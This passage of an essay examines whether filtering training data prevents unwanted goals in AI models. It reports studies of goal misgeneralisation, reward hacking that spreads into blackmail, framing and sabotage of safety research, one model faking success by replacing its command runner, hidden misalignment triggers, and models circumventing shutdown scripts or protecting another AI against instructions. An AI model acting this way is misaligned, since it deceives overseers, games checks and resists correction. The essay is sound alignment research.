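Lehrman's question also applies to AI training. A developer who filters a dataset should ask what the model is still exposed to, which may include its own behaviour. Removing every outside example of a behaviour does not remove the examples that the model produces during reinforcement learning, just as the duckling in its egg still hears its own calls.

The finches are a poorer guide to networks because their copying habits evolved. A network with random starting parameters has general leanings, such as a bias toward simple solutions, but it has no inherited behavior to return to, as the finches do with their ancestral song. If developers withhold something from all of its training, the network can rebuild it only from the remaining data or from what it discovers for itself.

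Fine-tuning is more like the case of the finches. The model already has many tendencies from earlier training, and these can fill in whatever the fine-tuning examples leave open. This probably happened with most of the habits of Rosser and Lee's assistant. Filtering the pretraining data is closer to changing how a species evolved than to isolating a young bird, because it can remove tendencies that filtering the fine-tuning data cannot.

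Critical periods also give developers less protection than the kitten experiments might suggest. Closing a kitten's eye deprives its brain of basic input that much later learning depends on, while filtering flattery or fraud out of training data removes something much narrower and leaves the model's general abilities intact. The filtering is probably more like early training on upside-down images, which did no lasting harm, than on blurred ones, so the model should still be able to learn the filtered habit later.

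A kitten's owner cannot restore its early flexibility at will, but anyone who can retrain a network can raise the learning rate, reset some of the parameters or change the data mixture. In these experiments, such changes were often enough to reopen a learning period that had seemed closed.

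## What it takes to keep out an unwanted goal

While a kitten that can't use one eye loses an ability, a learner that misses certain situations can gain a goal that nobody intended. This happens when two goals call for the same behaviour in every training situation, so nothing in training indicates which one to adopt.

### Goals learned from what is missing

Two research groups, led by Lauro Langosco and Rohin Shah, studied this problem in 2021 and 2022 and called it goal misgeneralisation, in which a learner stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) retells a famous example, in which a video game agent earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right rather than to look for the coin. It could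 have learned the difference only from levels with the coin somewhere else.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how many "distinguishing" levels training needs. A level is distinguishing if an agent can pursue a stand-in, or proxy, goal perfectly and still do badly at the intended one. In their simplest environment, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is usually in the top left corner. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner. Most levels with the cheese away from the corner are distinguishing.

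Suppose scores range from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that always heads for the corner does as well as possible on all the other levels, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. In practice, training ends with an agent that is only close to the best, say within ε of it. The corner-seeking agent is close enough whenever

α ≤ ε

If 10 in 1,000 levels have the cheese elsewhere, the agent loses at most 0.01 in training, but it could fail almost everywhere if the cheese moved after training. This proves only that training can produce such an agent. To find out when it does, the researchers trained agents on randomly drawn levels and varied the share of distinguishing levels. The last row of the table comes from Langosco and colleagues' earlier work.

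| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Coin at the end of a level | Collect the coin | Run right | 2% was enough; they tried no smaller share above zero |

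So a few counterexamples may not be enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried choosing levels by the agent's regret, which is

regret = best possible score on the level − the agent's score

The corner-seeking agent's regret is zero when the cheese is in the corner and high when it isn't. Training that focuses on high-regret levels therefore picks out the distinguishing levels, even if nobody has identified the proxy goal. With this method, a 1% share of distinguishing levels was enough in the first maze. The most advanced version worked in all three environments at every nonzero share the researchers tried, down to 0.001%.

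That version knew the best possible score on each level, which developers of real systems usually don't. When one version had to estimate that score from the agent's own attempts, it did worse on keys and chests than random sampling. When training started with no distinguishing levels, the method worked only if it could create them by editing other levels.

Withholding has a serious problem because it can remove the examples that distinguish the wanted goal from the unwanted one. Suppose a developer removes every conversation in which a user is badly wrong, because models tend to flatter such users. In the conversations that remain, honesty and agreement mostly lead to the same answer, so the model could learn either goal. The developer would do better to keep the conversations with mistaken users and reward honest answers, as long as the scoring rule can recognize honesty there.

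### Removing talk of AI or adding better examples

Text can also suggest goals to a language model directly. The web contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or refuse to be switched off, and a model may draw on these when a developer tells it to act as an AI assistant. To test this, Tice and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different selections of text. Their filter targeted both general discussion of AI and menacing non-human minds such as the computer HAL 9000, and flagged about 9% of the pretraining data. For other models, they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved well or badly when the stakes were high.

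The researchers then asked the models 4,174 questions. Each question offered a good action and a misaligned one, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, that would serve many different goals. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers held out the other 1,503 to test whether the lessons would carry over to situations the documents didn't cover. They also retested every model after fine-tuning it on about two million conversations and training it on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

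| Pretraining data | Main questions | Held-out questions | Main, after further training | Held-out, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Unfiltered, good examples added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Filtered, good examples added | 4% | 4% | 16% | 13% |
| Unfiltered, bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
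| Unfiltered, bad examples added only in midtraining | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |

Filtering reduced misaligned choices on both sets of questions, so ordinary text about AI seems to contribute to them. But the unfiltered model's rate of 45% is close to the 50% that random guessing would give, so it may have had no clear leaning. On a separate personality test, the filtered model's answers were also closer to chance than the unfiltered model's. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had little idea of how an AI system should behave.

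Adding good examples had a much larger and more lasting effect than filtering. On the main questions, the advantage from filtering shrank from 14 points to 4 after further training, although it was 10 points when the prompt told the models they were AI assistants. The advantage from good examples was still 22 points. Doing both worked slightly better than adding good examples alone at first, but not after further training.

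Many of the good examples describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, whereas the filtered model had read almost nothing about such decisions. The examples also had to be close to the test situations. Classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion produced a far smaller improvement.

Surprisingly, the model given bad examples throughout pretraining ended up better behaved than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest the explanation others gave for similar results from training on 4chan posts, that a model familiar with bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. But the model given bad examples only in midtraining ended up worse than the unfiltered one. Perhaps further training needs more exposure to the subject to build on, since the first model was trained on about ten times as many of these documents. The difference could also be due to chance,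 because the researchers had the resources for only one pretraining run for each mixture.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports testing the same documents on a more capable model, similar in size to o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on good examples, another on bad ones and a third on neither, then trained all three to reason, without any safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copy trained on good examples still behaved best and the one trained on bad examples worst, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, both copies trained on the documents behaved as well as or better than the copy trained without them. On agentic tasks, all three behaved about equally well overall.

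OpenAI raises the possibility that reading about misbehaviour of either kind makes the subject more salient to the model, so it learns good behaviour faster later. If so, a developer who deletes the subject entirely may lose this benefit.

Other ways of teaching good conduct have generalized more widely. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave, then fine-tuned them to follow it. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on which specification the documents discussed, and the method substantially reduced misaligned behaviour in agents. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) rewarded good conduct in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of tests, including in areas the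 training had not covered. Like replacing the answers to Gemini's role-play prompts, these methods give the model something to learn in place of the unwanted goal.

### Removing the behaviour that a goal grows from

Developers may also be able to keep out a goal by removing an earlier behaviour that leads to it. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models which learned to hack programming tasks became misaligned in ways unrelated to programming. They pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Models that didn't learn to hack didn't change in this way.

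In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced this with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs into its code. The prompt mentioned both tricks. They then scored the model on ten measures of misalignment. In one scenario, it could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a monitoring system, and in another it could frame a colleague for breaking the law.

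Misalignment rose as the models began to hack, but not in runs where the models never learned to hack. The training tasks contained no blackmail, so a filter for blackmail would have removed nothing, yet closing the loopholes still prevented the increase. An advantage of withholding an experience early in the chain is that developers don't need to foresee everything that might develop from it.

But hacking doesn't always have this effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports an attempt at the UK AI Security Institute to reproduce MacDiarmid and colleagues' results. The models learned to hack fairly reliably, but the wider misalignment varied a lot. After learning about the hacks from invented documents and then hacking in training, one copy of a small Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of trials and another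 copy in 39%. Two copies of a larger Olmo model did so in 25% and 15%. In a different setup, the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, learned to hack and became less misaligned. The small Olmo model also became slightly more misaligned when the loopholes were closed, so closing them was not a perfect control.

Another experiment in 2026 found essentially no increase in misalignment on tests of deception, sabotage and cooperation with malicious users, even though the models had learned to hack. The researchers trained two open models, GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, on varied programming tasks with many loopholes. Both models learned to hack these tasks and also hacked more often in some environments they had never seen. GPT-OSS even replaced the program that ran its commands with one that always reported success.

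The models could become broadly misaligned, since fine-tuning them on insecure code had that effect. The researchers' best guess is that reinforcement learning had taught them a collection of programming tricks rather than a new character. These models also discovered the hacks themselves, whereas the earlier experiments described the hacks in documents or prompts. Those descriptions may have led the earlier models to represent hacking as a single trait of a bad character. Or the new training may have been too short or too narrow to change the models more deeply.

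Closing a loophole is worthwhile in any case because it prevents the hack. It also prevents wider misalignment if the model associates hacking with bad character, an association that probably comes from pretraining.

### Telling the model that the hack is allowed

If the danger lies in this association, developers might be able to break it without closing the loophole. One method they can try is inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that presents the unwanted behaviour as acceptable. In Jose and Stastny's version, the prompt stated that the model's only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking was fine in this case. The model still learned to hack, but when tested without the instruction, its misalignment score was close to that of models that had never hacked.

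As with the blackmailing Gemini model, we can imagine training as a choice between two characters, here a dishonest assistant and an obedient one. Suppose the dishonest assistant is five times as likely to hack. Ten hacks then multiply the odds of the dishonest character by 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million. If the prompt permits hacking, an obedient assistant would hack too, so each hack is much weaker evidence of character. If both are equally likely to hack, the odds never change. But the prompt has to make them almost exactly equally likely. If the dishonest assistant is still 1.05 times as likely to hack, 200 hacks multiply the odds by about 17,000.

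The method adds an instruction so that training on bad answers doesn't give the model a bad character. This is the reverse of what happened with GPT-4o-mini, which hacked more after training on honest answers because researchers had removed the instruction that prompted them.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also found inoculation effective, but Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit in their models. Developers also have to apply the method during the training that causes the problem, so Jose and Stastny tried to protect a model in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards, the model spoke well of reward hacking, even when the researchers argued against it.

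After the model given the documents learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models that had not been given them. On a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five runs without documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Part of this difference existed before the model hacked, because the documents alone made it more likely to disrupt monitoring in one of the tests. Leaving out that test didn't change the overall result.

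The same technique did work for a connection the model didn't already have. When models were trained on documents in which reward hackers judged actions by their consequences and then learned to hack, they also gave consequentialist answers to ethical questions more often. Jose and Stastny conclude that, at the scale they tested, such documents can create a new association more easily than override one from pretraining. The model's stated opinion was a poor indicator of which had happened.

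Inoculation can also hide the problem rather than remove it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless facts that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked its name in the format used for those facts, the model answered Hitler 31% of the time. They then trained ten more models with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without the instruction, seven of the ten gave this answer at most 1% of the time. With it, the rate was nearly 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the answer back in some models.

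These examples came from other sources, whereas a model in reinforcement learning writes its own. The researchers therefore also trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to give false answers. When the test included that instruction, 22% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 12% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. After training on its own answers, instructions that only resembled the original no longer had any effect. Inoculation may therefore work better in reinforcement learning than in fine-tuning on answers from other sources.

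Dubiński and colleagues found similar hidden effects when they mixed bad examples with harmless ones instead of explaining them. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. But when someone wrote that they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. A filter that misses some bad examples could have the same effect, so developers should also test the model with prompts that resemble the removed material.

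### Three possible reasons to avoid shutdown

Shutdown avoidance could come from at least three sources, and withholding experiences would affect each one differently. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) tested 13 models in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, an experiment that Thorstad (2026) describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The models solved mathematics problems one at a time, and partway through they learned that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. Three models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the script and carried on 88% to 95% of the time.

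The first possible source of the goal is text that the model imitates. A model trained on many stories about computers that fight for survival may continue the pattern in a similar situation. Developers could filter out those stories, as Tice and colleagues did. But people and animals try to stay alive in nearly every kind of writing, and developers can't remove every example. Adding stories about AI systems that accept shutdown is more practical.

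The second source is reward for finishing tasks. Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for finishing a task and nothing otherwise, and has an 80% chance of finishing if it ignores a request to stop. Ignoring the request then earns 0.8 on average, while stopping earns nothing. Developers might respond by leaving interrupted tasks out of training, as in Soares's story about the biology laboratory. That would remove the reward for ignoring requests to stop, but the model would never learn whether its goal was to finish the task or to do what its operators want.

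Interrupted tasks are therefore distinguishing levels, so developers should include them rather than withhold them, and should reward stopping with more than 0.8. The maze experiments suggest that a handful of such tasks might not be enough, although a language model could need a very different share.

The third source is reasoning about means, since a model with almost any goal can work out that it can't achieve it while switched off. Thorstad discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley that makes this precise. An agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make someone less likely to press it, or make them more likely to. If U is the value to the agent of what happens when nobody presses the button, P the value when someone does, and q the probability of a press, the agent expects

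(1 − q) · U + q · P

Suppose the probability of a button press, q, is 0.5 if the agent does nothing, 0.1 if it interferes and 0.9 if it encourages a press. If the agent values the outcome without a press at U = 10 and the outcome with one at P = 4, these choices are worth 7, 9.4 and 4.6, so it interferes. If P rises to 12, they are worth 11, 10.2 and 11.8, so it encourages its own shutdown. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about these outcomes and not about whether it tampered with the button.

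Withholding can do little about this source, because a model can make the inference without seeing an example of resisting shutdown. Developers could instead try to teach respect for what people want, which would count against interference just as Thorstad's values count against robbing a bank.

Since each source leads to different predictions, experiments could separate them:

| Test | Imitated text | Reward for finishing | Reasoning about means |
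|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrain without stories of AI systems resisting shutdown | Resistance falls | Little change | Little change |
| Announce the shutdown after the task is finished | Little change | Resistance stops | Resistance stops, unless the model has other goals |
| Reward stopping in many training tasks | Hard to predict | Resistance falls, at least in similar tasks | Resistance may return when the model finds a new reason |
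| Give the model a goal that its own shutdown would serve | Still resists | Accepts shutdown if that finishes the task | Accepts shutdown or brings it about |

The first test requires pretraining two otherwise identical models, then giving both the same further training. It should also include a relearning test to check whether something other than the stories had already taught the filtered model most of the behaviour.

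The evidence so far best fits the explanation that models resist shutdown because they were rewarded for finishing tasks, at least for the mathematics task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in this setting and found that the model was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. It stopped resisting when the researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority. Thorstad reports that three leading models also stopped resisting when the researchers explained that a more capable system would replace them, although a goal of surviving should have made them resist more.

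Clearer instructions worked less well in Schlatter and colleagues' experiment. Asking models to allow the shutdown lowered resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else. In some versions of the experiment, models interfered up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to.

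Other results are harder to explain by a wish to finish the task. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers asked seven models to do a task that would shut down another AI model. All seven went out of their way to protect it, defying their instructions. One possible explanation is that the models were imitating stories about loyalty, and another is that they were reasoning from some value they already held.

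OpenAI's experiment with invented documents also gives some support to the imitation explanation. In one test, the model was threatened with replacement and had an opportunity for blackmail. The copy that had read about well-behaved AI systems did better than the copy that had read about misbehaving ones. That difference was unusual among the tests that used realistic conversations, and this was the only one of those tests where reinforcement learning didn't improve the models' behaviour.

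Several sources may affect the same model, which makes it easy to misjudge the effect of withholding experiences. Suppose each of the three, acting independently, would make a model resist shutdown in half of all trials. Together they produce resistance in 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, of trials. If a developer removes every trace of one source, the rate falls only to 75%. A developer who looked only at this rate might conclude that the filter had hardly worked, even though it had completely removed the source it targeted.
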